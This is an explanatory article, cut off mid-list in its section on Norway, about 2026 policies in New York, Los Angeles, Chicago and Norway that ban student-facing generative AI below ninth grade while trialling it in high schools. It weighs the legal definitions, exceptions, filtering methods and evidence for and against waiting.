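# Keeping AI out of elementary and middle schools while testing it in high schools under state control

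## The proposal and how it arose

Since 2025, lawmakers, parents and school officials in the United States have argued over a proposal to bar pupils below ninth grade, up to about age 14, from using artificial intelligence in class. High-school students could use it only in supervised trials that a public authority runs or approves. New York City put a similar policy into effect for the 2026–27 school year, and a bill in the New York State Legislature would make the ban for younger pupils law.

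The dispute is mostly about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that produces new text, images, speech or other content in response to a request. Student-facing tools, such as chatbots and AI tutors, give their output directly to students. Teacher-facing tools give it to teachers, who may be drafting a quiz or translating a letter home, and who decide what reaches the class. The two big city bans of 2026 restrict student-facing tools but leave teachers largely free to use AI. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* takes its title from this contrast.

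American schooling runs from kindergarten, at about age 5, to twelfth grade, at about 18. "K-8" means elementary and middle school, kindergarten through eighth grade, and high school is ninth through twelfth. New York City's schools also take children from age two, so the city's ban starts at that age. A moratorium is a ban with an end date, after which officials must renew, change or drop it.

US states hold legal authority over schools and leave most of the running of them to about 13,000 local districts. The federal government pays roughly a tenth of the cost and can attach conditions to its money, but it may not prescribe a curriculum. Districts differ in who is in charge. New York's mayor appoints the schools chancellor, Los Angeles has an elected board of seven, and Chicago elected all 21 members of its board for the first time in November 2026. A ban can therefore come from a legislature,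 a mayor, a board or, as happened in Los Angeles, administrators acting without their board's knowledge. "State control" of the high-school tests means control by any of these public bodies, including a city school system.

### From the ChatGPT blocks to the bans of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and school districts began banning it within weeks. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles blocked the chatbot in December and New York City in January 2023, with Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland following soon after. Pupils could now have a chatbot complete their assignments, and they were adopting it faster than their teachers. The blocks did not last. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's chancellor, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was considering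 a looser policy.

Los Angeles ended up with an age limit lower than ninth grade. Dale wrote in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that students aged 13 and over could use AI tools under school supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship".

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to promote AI in schools. He set up a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition, called for partnerships with companies to supply teaching materials, and instructed the Education Department to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI. An executive order binds federal agencies, not school districts, so districts can decline to take part.

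State guidance dealt with how schools should use AI. According to the Manhattan Institute's *One Size Does Not Fit All*, no state had systematically asked whether children should use it at all and, if so, from what stage of development.

In New York, parents, teachers and students formed the AI Moratorium Coalition in the autumn of 2025 to seek a two-year pause on AI in every grade. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson and the other signatories petitioned the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to sign no new contracts for AI products and to halt the student-facing and data-mining tools already in use. They wrote about weakened critical thinking, but also about a reading program that collects recordings of children's voices, the electricity and water that data centers consume, and money that could pay for smaller classes. They compared AI with cellphones,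 which schools had banned successfully but "ten years too late". Their case is broader than the case for an age limit, because objections such as data centers' water use apply equally to high schools and give no reason to end a ban at eighth grade.

New York City's first proposal set no limits on AI by grade. The draft guidance, which New York City Public Schools (2026) released on 24 March 2026, used a "traffic light" to sort uses of AI by risk. Staff could use AI to brainstorm, schedule and draft routine messages, but not to grade, counsel pupils, monitor behavior or work out accommodations for pupils with disabilities. Kamar Samuels, the new chancellor, described AI as a "powerful tool" for saving teachers time. Almost all use by students fell under the yellow light, which in practice left the decision to each teacher, as Mills Rodrigo reported. The public had until 8 May to comment.

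The comments were hostile, and officials began to retreat before the comment period ended. In April, two days before an oversight panel was to vote on Next Generation Technology High School, Samuels halted plans for it. The AI-focused school in Manhattan was to open with about 100 ninth graders. The panel's chair, Gregory Faulkner, did not believe any member would have voted for it, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*. Faulkner also objected to the school's selective admissions, so AI was not the only problem. But Haimson had never seen parents angrier about anything in 25 years of education advocacy in the city.

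By June the campaign had the support of 29 of the City Council's 51 members, who signed a letter criticizing the draft for insufficient engagement with parents and teachers and for neglect of student privacy, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). Later that month Samuels shelved the draft and admitted that it had "missed the mark". In July principals had to stop buying software.

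On 2 September 2026, a week before classes began, Mamdani and Samuels announced the replacement. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) sets out a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the system. High schools get compulsory lessons about AI, some career courses that use it, and five small pilots of AI tools. A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and outside experts will study the results and deliver its recommendations in April 2027, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

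Los Angeles reached its own ban the same day, by an odder route. Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group, had spent a year campaigning against classroom laptops and tablets over the objections of Carvalho, who had dismissed the complaints as "newly informed privilege" (Washington Examiner, *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*). In June 2026 the school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, but it set no limits on AI and left that to a committee. At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, senior administrators told members that they had already blocked generative AI for all students on district devices. They had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote. Kelly Gonez, a board member who had thought the old policy was still in force, responded, "Breaking news here in the committee," according to Blume (2026) in *LAUSD Adopts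 Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Nick Melvoin, another member, did not object to the ban but was uneasy that the board had never voted for it. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to say thank you instead.

The Los Angeles moratorium covers about 378,000 students, fewer than New York's, but it applies to every grade, including high school. It is not an example of the two-part proposal because it has no age cutoff and no program for testing AI. New York's policy is the closest existing policy to the proposal.

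Both cities had banned a chatbot before and given up within months, so the 2026 bans may not last either. One difference is that the earlier blocks were an administrative reaction to a single new product, while the New York policy followed a year of organized pressure and the Los Angeles one grew out of a campaign against screens that had lasted about as long. Mills Rodrigo expects that any rollback will "almost certainly" meet organized opposition. That seems right, though it has no bearing on whether the bans help children learn.

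### The New York bill

The state bill that would most plainly ban AI for younger pupils predates the city's policy. Robert Carroll, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, introduced it as A.9190 on 3 November 2025, the day before New Yorkers elected Mamdani. The Assembly referred it to its education committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A09190* (2025). Senator Robert Jackson introduced the companion bill, S.10133, on 30 April 2026.

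The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026) provides that "No artificial intelligence shall be used in classrooms in schools prior to ninth grade". It makes exceptions for some work with pupils who have disabilities and for planning by staff, and its definition of AI covers far more than generative AI. The ban would begin on the first of July after enactment. It has no end date, so it is not a moratorium, and a future legislature would have to repeal it to end it.

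The bill has no provisions on high schools, so it doesn't set up any AI tests there. Under it, a ninth grader could use any AI tool the district allowed, with or without supervision. The high-school half of the proposal is modeled on the city's policy rather than on anything from Albany.

Neither house has passed the bill. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10133* (2026) lists the Senate version only as introduced. If the bill does not pass before the two-year session ends at the close of December 2026, it will lapse, and Carroll and Jackson would need to file it again in January. Both men have meanwhile praised the city for acting. Carroll, who sits on the city's advisory panel, noted that he had introduced "similar legislation" and argued that early schooling should rest on proven methods, "not experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". That argument is a natural defense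 of the K-8 ban, but it is harder to reconcile with the city's high-school pilots, which are experiments on slightly older children.

### Who stands where

Mamdani presents the New York policy as a rejection of the technology industry's claim that AI in early education is inevitable, and as a year for studying the effects. Samuels has changed position the most, from the permissive draft of March to the moratorium of September, but has consistently held that older students need to learn how to handle AI before they graduate. Governor Kathy Hochul commended the city's plan.

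The people who campaigned hardest for a ban support only half of the proposal. The AI Moratorium Coalition called the policy a "step in the right direction" but objected to the high-school pilots, the freedom staff keep, and the lack of measures for judging the tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in an activist caucus of the teachers' union, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers are "extremely vulnerable", citing their mental health and the use of chatbots as free therapy. On this view, the restrictions should not loosen in ninth grade.

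The union, the United Federation of Teachers, has been more cautious. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, gave a supportive quote for the March draft about the need for "common-sense guardrails". By late summer, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*, he was calling AI "a very dangerous thing" and urging schools to avoid new products until someone had properly vetted them. Teachers nationally are worried too. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 55% said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it. These opinions about students' habits don't show whether a supervised classroom tool would do the same harm.

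The bans have critics in education as well as in industry. Janice Jackson, a former chief executive of the Chicago schools, told Axios that technology benefits pupils with special needs or limited English, saying "We shouldn't throw that out." Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reported the argument that children will need AI skills after graduation and that school, with a teacher present, is the best place to learn them.

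Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on the city's task force, credited the mayor and chancellor with listening to all sides, but asked for more time with AI in high school and some "age-appropriate learning" in the younger grades. Google has been much more forceful. It made Gemini broadly available to K-12 schools in 2026, and in November it announced that schools that turned off its AI tools would lose access to Google Search, as Rogelberg reported in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’* (2026). A district with a ban would have to choose between its policy and the search engine its pupils use. Parents from eight states sued the company on 1 December in a federal court in Texas. They want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google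 End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

### Chicago after the election

In September, Chicago looked like the next big city to act. A parent group, Illinois Families for Public Schools, had asked every candidate in the November school board election to sign a pledge whose main item was a three-year moratorium on generative AI for educators and students of all ages. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) reports that 23 of the 45 candidates had signed by 1 September. Other candidates and some district officials thought the moratorium went too far because it would take useful tools away from teachers and leave them less able to help students use AI thoughtfully.

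Jessica Biggs, who signed the pledge on 7 August, won the board presidency on 3 November. Her rival Hilario Dominguez had also signed, so the pledge did not divide them. AI was not the main issue in the election, which Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) described as a contest between the Chicago Teachers Union and groups that favor school choice, with the school-choice side on course for a thin majority. Kelleher's *Chicago School Board Election Results* (2026) gives early results for the first nine subdistricts, where eight contests had been decided. According to the signatures on Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates*, five of the eight winners had signed and three had never replied. Including Biggs, six members had therefore signed. A majority is eleven, so five more would have to come from the other twelve seats.

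Pledges are also weak evidence of how board members will vote. By the organizers' count, 12 of the 21 members of the outgoing board had committed to the pledge by the end of August, but the board has not adopted a moratorium. When a board committee asked for an update on 3 December, the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, promised filters that would remove AI summaries from Google Search, as Los Angeles had already done, and mentioned talks about other search engines. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reported "no word on an AI moratorium". The district is drafting an AI policy to bring to the board with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts. Biggs and the other new members take their seats in January 2027.

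## What a classroom AI ban covers

The New York bill, New York City's policy and the Los Angeles moratorium restrict different technologies in different places. The bill has by far the widest definition. The New York State Senate text defines AI as "any machine-based system that makes decisions based on algorithms", or on machine learning or "data-driven modeling". An algorithm is a set of steps that leads from an input to a result, and nearly all software runs on algorithms. The ban's main limit is that it applies only "in classrooms", so it doesn't cover homework and probably doesn't cover the school library. Inside the classroom, it applies to teachers as well as pupils because it forbids the use of AI without specifying a user.

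New York City restricts much less. Its rule is that "software that uses student-facing generative AI is not permitted" through eighth grade. New York City Public Schools defines generative AI as systems that create new content in response to a user's instructions. The city also classifies systems that only find patterns or make predictions as AI, but the moratorium does not cover them. The policy applies to preschools under contract with the city and to outside organizations that teach in school buildings during the day. It does not define "student-facing", and several of the hard cases below depend on that term.

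The Los Angeles school board never voted on the district's moratorium, so its terms come only from officials' remarks. Blume reported that administrators blocked generative AI for all students on district-owned devices "until further notice". A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restriction covers the 2026–27 school year, while the district reviews safeguards and classroom uses. The block also applies when a student signs in to a district account on a personal laptop. The district has no other rule on personal devices.

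### Exceptions

| | New York bill | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with disabilities | Diagnosis and "explicit instruction interventions" | Assistive technology in a pupil's disability plan, plus other "necessary tools" | Officials described no exception |
| Diagnostic tests | Exempt, perhaps only for pupils with disabilities | Exempt from screen-time limits, not from the AI moratorium | Officials described no exception |
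| English learners | No exception | "Necessary tools" | Officials described no exception |
| Teachers and other staff | Planning and administration | Planning and operational tasks, using approved tools | No bar on teachers' use |

The bill allows AI for "diagnostic purposes or explicit instruction interventions for students with disabilities". In explicit instruction, the teacher demonstrates a skill in small steps and then has the pupil practice it. The exception doesn't clearly cover software that turns speech into text for a child who can't hold a pencil, because that software neither diagnoses the child nor teaches in this way. It is also unclear whether "for students with disabilities" applies to "diagnostic purposes". If it does, a school could not give a whole class a reading test that adjusts its questions to each pupil's answers.

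Federal law would protect some of these children however the bill is worded. Schools must write an Individualized Education Program (IEP) for each child in special education, and they write "504 plans" for other children who need accommodations for a disability. New York City Public Schools acknowledges that it must supply the technology in these plans regardless of its AI policy. Los Angeles has the same duty, even though its officials mentioned no exceptions.

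English learners have no such plan. New York City promises them continued access to necessary tools but doesn't say how to determine which tools are necessary or who decides. Under the bill, a fifth grader who had just arrived from Ecuador could not use a translation app in class. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that some translation apps and programs that read text aloud now run on generative AI. A ban limited to generative AI can therefore prohibit these tools too.

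### Grading, monitoring and companion chatbots

Separately from the moratorium, New York City bars staff from using AI to grade, monitor behavior, or make decisions about placement, promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may provide counseling, and qualified professionals develop all special-education documents. Much of this carries over from the March draft. These rules refer to "AI" rather than "generative AI" and set no grade limit, so they also cover high schools and older kinds of software. For example, a principal could not decide who repeats ninth grade by using a statistical model that predicts which students will fail, even though the model generates no text. Software that scores a multiple-choice quiz against an answer key is presumably still allowed, since it neither finds patterns nor predicts anything.

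The bill has no rule on grading. A sixth-grade teacher could have a chatbot mark essays after school, as an administrative task outside the classroom.

Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. New York City is prohibiting them on school devices, according to a statement from the AI Moratorium Coalition in K-12 Dive. The moratorium already keeps them from younger pupils, so in practice the ban affects high schools. The ban is based on a product's purpose, though, and a lonely teenager can confide in a general-purpose chatbot just as easily.

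### Hard cases

A conventional spell checker compares each word with a dictionary and underlines the ones it can't find. That is a decision based on an algorithm, so on a literal reading the bill bans spell checkers from every elementary classroom. It would also ban the web filters that schools use to block AI, because an algorithm determines which pages a pupil may open, although a district could call filtering an administrative purpose. Carroll and Jackson presumably intend neither result. A court might decide that a spell checker only makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the pupil. But the bill doesn't list any exempt software. It requires the state education commissioner to issue guidance on permissible uses, but doesn't clearly give the commissioner power to narrow the definition.

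New York City allows ordinary spell checkers because they create nothing, but it probably doesn't allow tools that rewrite whole sentences. Predictive text, which offers to finish a phrase, is harder to classify. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that some predictive text now runs on generative models. But it appears without any instruction from the user, and the city's definition requires one. The Los Angeles ban also allows spell checkers and is similarly unclear about predictive text.

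Adaptive math programs are a more serious problem for the bill. Such a program estimates from a pupil's answers which skills are weak, then picks the next problem from a bank that people wrote in advance. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a market survey by a nonprofit that reviews curricula, classifies these programs as predictive AI or machine learning and notes that machine learning has powered educational software for decades. The bill would ban them below ninth grade, except perhaps for diagnosis or for pupils with disabilities. This ban is the most consequential difference between the bill and the city policy, because it would remove products that schools were using long before ChatGPT.

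The city's screen-time policy applies to the math program, though its moratorium doesn't. Pupils through second grade get no individual screen time, and the city recommends daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3–5 and 45 minutes in grades 6–8. A program that moves a pupil down a level might also break the rule against AI placement decisions, if "placement" includes levels within a program. Los Angeles permits the program as long as it generates nothing, but a school may have trouble finding out whether it does. EdReports studied the public materials of ten companies and found that almost none state what type of AI a product uses unless the AI is generative.

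Amira is a reading tutor that listens while a child reads aloud and responds to mistakes. Under the bill, a teacher could use it with a dyslexic second grader but not with a classmate who has no disability, unless the session counted as a diagnostic test. The city's wording doesn't make clear whether such a tutor is banned. Recognizing speech creates no content, and a child who reads a story aloud isn't giving the software instructions, but a spoken correction that the program composes on the spot is new audio. City officials ended the use of Amira, though a pupil whose IEP requires a tutor of this kind could presumably keep one. In Los Angeles, the tutor's status depends on whether administrators count it as a generative AI platform.

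A seventh-grade teacher might type a question into a chatbot and project the answer for the class to criticize. The bill forbids this, although the teacher could print the answer beforehand, as planning, and hand out copies. Los Angeles allows the demonstration because its ban concerns students' access. New York City's position is unclear. Its screen-time rules let teachers use computers and smart boards with a whole class, but that permission doesn't mention AI. Staff may use AI for "instructional planning and operational tasks", but a live demonstration is neither. The demonstration is allowed if "student-facing" means that students operate the tool, but not if it means that they see the output before the teacher has checked it.

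A live assistant that advises the teacher during a lesson, for example by suggesting a follow-up question on the teacher's own screen, shows pupils nothing, so neither city's moratorium applies to it. New York City's other rules might still apply. The city would have to review how an assistant that listens to the room handles children's voices, and an assistant that flags inattentive pupils would amount to behavior monitoring. Under the bill, the only argument for allowing a live assistant is that choosing the next question counts as planning. That argument seems weak, since the exception pairs planning with administration, which teachers mostly do away from pupils.

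The last hard case, which schools met in August 2026, is a familiar product that gains an AI feature overnight. Teachers use Google Classroom to hand out and collect work, and until then its Gemini tab had been open only to students aged 18 and over. Google (2026) announced that the tab was on by default for students of all ages, except where administrators had already turned it off. Students could use it to make study guides and practice quizzes or get help with assignments. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that an Ohio high school principal learned of the change from a news story. Google responded that it had published the plan in June and that administrators could switch Gemini off at any time.

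Read literally, New York City's rule excludes all of Google Classroom once its Gemini tab is on, because the rule prohibits "software" rather than individual features. The city disabled Gemini instead. This and the end of Amira suggest that officials drop a product only when they can't switch off its AI. Los Angeles also bars students from the new tab, but only if someone notices it has been added. The update would hardly matter under the bill, because almost any online platform already meets the bill's definition of AI.

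Products that serve both teachers and students raise a similar problem. Some products in the EdReports survey use the same data for a teacher's dashboard and a student's exercises. One of New York City's high-school pilots involves Brisk Teaching, which sells AI tools that run alongside Google's. Students in the pilot are to use Brisk's tools for 20 to 40 minutes a week. A middle-school teacher could still plan lessons with such a product if the city had approved it for staff, but the school would have to be able to turn off the student features.

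### How schools block AI

Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education-technology organization Digital Promise, doubts that a ban can work. "It's like asking someone to remove added sugar in your food," he told K-12 Dive. Kelly Clancy, a New York City parent who leads a group that campaigns for caution about AI in schools, told Klein that giving up because AI is everywhere is "a lazy argument", and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Lee suspects that districts, despite what their announcements imply, only want to turn off chatbots and tools that write a student's essay or solve a math problem. Schools can get much closer to doing that than to removing all generative AI.

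Los Angeles uses a web filter called Lightspeed. Dale reported that when a student opens a site or app on a district Chromebook, the filter checks its category and blocks it if it is listed as an AI tool, and that a comparable program does the same on tablets. In practice, the filter's list of AI tools largely determines what the ban covers. The weakness of this method is that it sorts whole sites and apps, so allowing Canva or PowerPoint, which students use to make posters and slides, can also allow their generative features. Students doing research may also land on AI-written pages, labeled or not.

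New York City also reviews software before schools can use it. Its review system, ERMA, checks whether a product protects pupils' data. It doesn't yet test for bias or for whether the product helps pupils learn, though the city has promised an "exhaustive review" of all its technology that would consider results and earlier research. Staff may not accept free software that would otherwise cost money, so schools can't use free offers to avoid purchasing rules. But vendors can add features after the purchase review, and the published policy doesn't require a new review after an update. Reviewers also depend on what companies disclose, and several companies in the EdReports survey did not reveal which AI model their product ran on.

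The remaining method is to switch off individual features. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* explains that administrators can turn off the Gemini tab for specific groups of users, and that students see it only if the district has also turned on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. This works well enough for one feature in one product, but Gemini appears on several platforms. In an interview with Jiang, Tammy Wincup, who runs the online-safety company Securly, compared turning it off to "whack-a-mole".

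For most of the autumn, the largest gap in the ban was Google Search, which by default puts an AI-written summary above its results. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested the AI features in Search on 180 homework assignments, and they completed all of them. Its *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* also warned that nobody, including administrators, could turn the features off. Disabling the Search service for student accounts didn't help. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, users without the service could still get the summaries, much as if they had signed out, and could still use Lens, Google's image-recognition tool. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting As* (2025) had already reported on a Los Angeles high-school teacher's alarm about Lens on school Chromebooks.

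Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the summaries. This was a weak measure because students could still read the answers, and those who could not open ChatGPT still had a tool that could do the same homework. In November the district disabled the summaries on school-issued devices, according to *Los Angeles schools block Google's AI features, consider dropping tech giant's products* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey). PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026) reported that the district made no formal announcement and that the change surprised parents and students.

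That fix may not last, because Google plans to tie Search to its AI tools starting in January 2027, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Ross (2026) explains in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that Search and several AI services will then be off by default for K-12 accounts until an administrator enables them. A district that turns Search back on may have to accept the AI built into it, which in New York City would expose children covered by the moratorium to student-facing generative AI. Districts could switch to another search engine, but Ross cautions that they would have to check its AI features too.

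## The argument for waiting until high school

The case for keeping AI from pupils below ninth grade rests on five premises, which politicians in New York and Norway tend to assert one at a time:

1. Children learn basic reading, writing and arithmetic through effortful practice.
2. Generative AI lets a pupil hand in finished work without doing the practice.
3. Younger pupils are worse than older ones at noticing that they have skipped the practice, at catching the software's errors, and at remembering that a chatbot is a machine.
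4. No proven benefit outweighs these risks.
5. Waiting until high school costs little, and officials can reverse the decision.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has good reason to keep student-facing AI out of K-8 for now. Only the third compares younger pupils with older ones, so the choice of an age limit depends heavily on it.

### Practice and effort

New York officials call this kind of effort "productive struggle". When the city announced its moratorium, Chancellor Samuels gave the examples of a first grader sounding out a word and an eighth grader learning to find x, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

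Such work matters because attention is limited. A beginner who sounds out a word letter by letter has little attention left for the sentence. After many repetitions, the child recognizes the word at sight and can think about what the sentence means. Similarly, a pupil who has to count up to seven times eight tends to lose track of the long division. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb conclude from decades of research that lasting learning requires students to engage actively with ideas, explain their reasoning, and revise their understanding after feedback. They apply this to learners in general and don't break it down by age.

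Struggle isn't always productive, though. A child who can't yet connect letters with sounds may stare at a page for ten minutes and learn nothing, and a child who keeps repeating a wrong step in long division will make it a habit. Practice helps when the task is within reach and someone corrects the mistakes, but a teacher with 25 pupils can't listen to each of them read every day. Software might supply some of that correction. Defenders of a ban can answer that a classroom aide or an older phonics program can supply it too, and that their argument requires only that the child does the reading or the sum. That premise seems sound, but it gives no reason to exclude a tool that listens while the child does the work.

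High-school students also need practice, since a ninth grader writing a first analytical essay is a beginner at that task. Robert Carroll, the sponsor of the New York bill, uses AI at work and contrasts adults with "children who have yet to master skills" in States Newsroom's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026). This distinction is between people who have a skill and people who don't, and age is a rough proxy for it.

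### Finished work without the practice

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using a tool to do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves. A shopping list offloads memory, and a calculator offloads arithmetic. Offloading does little harm when the product is what matters, as when an office worker has a chatbot draft a letter. But a teacher assigns a fourth grader a paragraph about volcanoes for the writing practice, which the child misses if a chatbot writes it.

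Generative AI takes over more of the task than older tools did. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to divide. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former middle-school math teacher, recalled at the New York announcement that years before ChatGPT, Photomath could solve a math problem from a photograph and show all the steps. Chatbots can do the same for almost any written assignment.

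The research that Barnard and colleagues review mostly fits this worry. Students often do better while they have an AI tool, but the gains don't reliably carry over to work they do alone. In one randomized study, high-school students who had practiced math with a general-purpose chatbot did worse on a later closed-book exam than students who had practiced without AI. In another study, students who used ChatGPT for a scientific inquiry task reported less mental effort and produced weaker arguments than students who used ordinary search engines. Results were more mixed in a third study, where students with an AI tutor learned more than students with only a textbook, but students with unrestricted access to AI spent less time reading the textbook. Barnard and colleagues don't give ages for the last two studies. They note that the well-designed research on student-facing tools came from colleges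 or from schools outside the United States.

Some of the evidence on younger pupils measures how they use AI rather than how much they learn. Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) reports a Danish government survey in which 44% of pupils in sixth and eighth grade, roughly ages 12 to 14, used AI for schoolwork in class or at home. Of those users, 23% had it supply answers to tasks they hadn't solved themselves, or about a tenth of all pupils surveyed, while 70% used it to explain something they didn't understand and 68% to get ideas. Pupils may underreport shortcuts, and asking a chatbot for ideas can also mean handing over some of the thinking. Still, most of these children were not using AI only to avoid work.

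Some AI tools are also designed to ask pupils what to try next and give them hints instead of answers. Barnard and colleagues conclude that a tool's design matters more than the technology behind it. They cite experiments in which students solved problems better on their own after using tools that led them through the reasoning than after using tools that simply gave answers. In the high-school math study, however, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

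Supporters of a ban can reply that even a hint spares the student part of the work, since deciding what to try next is often the hardest step. A persistent ten-year-old can keep asking until the last hint amounts to the answer. This is a serious problem with badly designed tutors, but a school could test for it before buying one. Offloading is therefore a good reason to ban tools that give answers, but to justify banning tools that coach, supporters also have to argue that a product should stay out of school until someone shows that it works.

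### Younger pupils as users

Norway's education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, argues that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well (Elster and Sørbø, 2026, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*). A chatbot can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so a reader often needs to know something about the subject to notice the mistake. Judy Robertson, a professor of digital learning at the University of Edinburgh, warned that AI's mistakes make it dangerous to rely on when children are first encountering critical concepts, according to Tes. The argument about errors weakens as models become more accurate, and elementary-school facts are among the easiest for them to get right.

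Self-regulation matters because pupils have to notice when they are using the tool instead of thinking, and then stop. Critical reflection includes understanding that a chatbot isn't a friend, even when its replies are friendly. Barnard and colleagues write that some students report using conversational AI as a companion, and that the effects on their well-being and relationships remain unclear.

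Younger children plausibly do worse on all of this, because self-control and the ability to judge one's own understanding improve through childhood and adolescence. But they improve gradually, and there is little evidence for a difference at any particular age. Nordtun's statement is a judgment and cites no comparison between age groups. Robertson's warning is about concepts that are new to the pupil, so it applies equally to a ninth grader's first chemistry lesson. And the clearest evidence of harm in the Stanford review comes from high-school students, whom the proposal would allow to use AI.

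Supporters could respond that if 16-year-olds rely on a chatbot, ten-year-olds will rely on it more. That's a reasonable guess, but teachers usually supervise younger pupils more closely. An elementary teacher usually spends most of the day with one class and sees much of the work as pupils produce it, while a high-school student writes more essays at home. In the Danish survey, 20% of fourth-grade teachers said they used generative AI together with their pupils. When a class composes a story aloud and the teacher types, no child can secretly have the AI do the assignment.

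Older students may have the same problem. Teenagers trying out New York City's pilot tools told Jo Anne Simon, a state assembly member, that they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to give them answers. Simon added that young people "don't necessarily know the difference". If that is right, it supports close supervision in high school more than a cutoff at ninth grade.

### The burden of proof

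Mayor Mamdani said in September, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle-school students, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. The evidence was sparse. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers. Only 20 had designs strong enough to establish cause and effect, and none of those tested a student-facing tool in an American K-12 school. Researchers have since begun to run such tests, with mixed results so far.

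The shortage of studies also weakens the case for the ban. Justin Reich, who studies digital media at MIT, told States Newsroom that if someone checked AI literacy documents or "even the moratorium documents" for evidence, many items would end up in the "we're making this up" column. Supporters of waiting answer that a school needs to justify putting a new product in front of children who can't refuse it, but doesn't need to justify teaching as before. Nordtun took this view in an April 2026 letter to parliament, Kunnskapsministeren's *Representantforslag 241 S (2025-2026) om å forhindre juks med kunstig intelligens* (2026), which calls for precaution and for fitting digital tools to pupils' ages.

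Schools often adopt textbooks and curricula without a randomized trial, and requiring proof for everything would rule out many materials they already use. A stricter test for AI makes sense only if AI carries a special risk, so supporters of waiting have to argue that students will let it do their thinking for them. That risk is much easier to see in a chatbot that writes essays than in a program that listens to a child read.

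Mamdani's distrust of company research is understandable, because vendors have little reason to publicize a failure, but it doesn't justify ignoring every such study. A reader can check whether the researchers assigned pupils randomly and chose their outcome measures in advance, and whether the company could block publication.

AI may also affect students' relationships with their teachers. Half of students in a Center for Democracy & Technology survey cited by States Newsroom said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Mamdani puts great weight on human contact in the early grades, and that concern would remain even if a tool raised test scores. Nordtun does acknowledge in Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* that good AI, used well, can promote learning in some situations, such as language teaching and individually adapted instruction. Norway's position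 is that schools can give such tools to the pupils who need them without giving them to everyone.

### What waiting costs

For most pupils, starting late with AI looks like a smaller risk than falling behind in reading. A fourth grader in the current school year will reach ninth grade in 2031, and what that child learns now about writing prompts will probably be out of date by then. New York City plans to teach its high-school students the essentials in two 45-minute modules a year. Weak reading at age nine is harder to fix, because every other subject soon depends on reading.

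Adopting a technology can also be harder to undo than postponing it. Solsvik (2026) reported in *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* that Norwegian schools took up tablets from 2010 onward and came to rely less on books and handwriting. The government is now proposing legislation to bring back more books. Nordtun has said that schools uncritically introduced digital devices to the youngest pupils and must not repeat that mistake with AI. New York City's one-year moratorium is easier to reverse, and Mamdani has promised to extend or amend it depending on the results. The state bill is less flexible because it has no end date.

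But reversing the policy may not undo its effects on children. If the city finds in 2027 that an AI reading tutor works, the pupils who struggled through third grade without it won't get the year back. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody knows whether those pupils lost anything, so the harm from waiting depends on how well the tools work. If AI tutors do little, pupils lose almost nothing by waiting. If some tutors help weak readers a lot, those children lose a lot by waiting, though nearly everyone else loses little. The harm also grows if the ban prevents researchers from finding out how well the tutors work.

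### Norway's three tiers

The Norwegian government announced its policy on 19 June 2026. It divides pupils into three groups:

- **Grades 1–7** (ages 6 to 13): for the most part, pupils should not have access to AI.
- **Grades 8–10** (lower secondary school): pupils can use AI gradually and cautiously, once their teachers know enough to instruct them.
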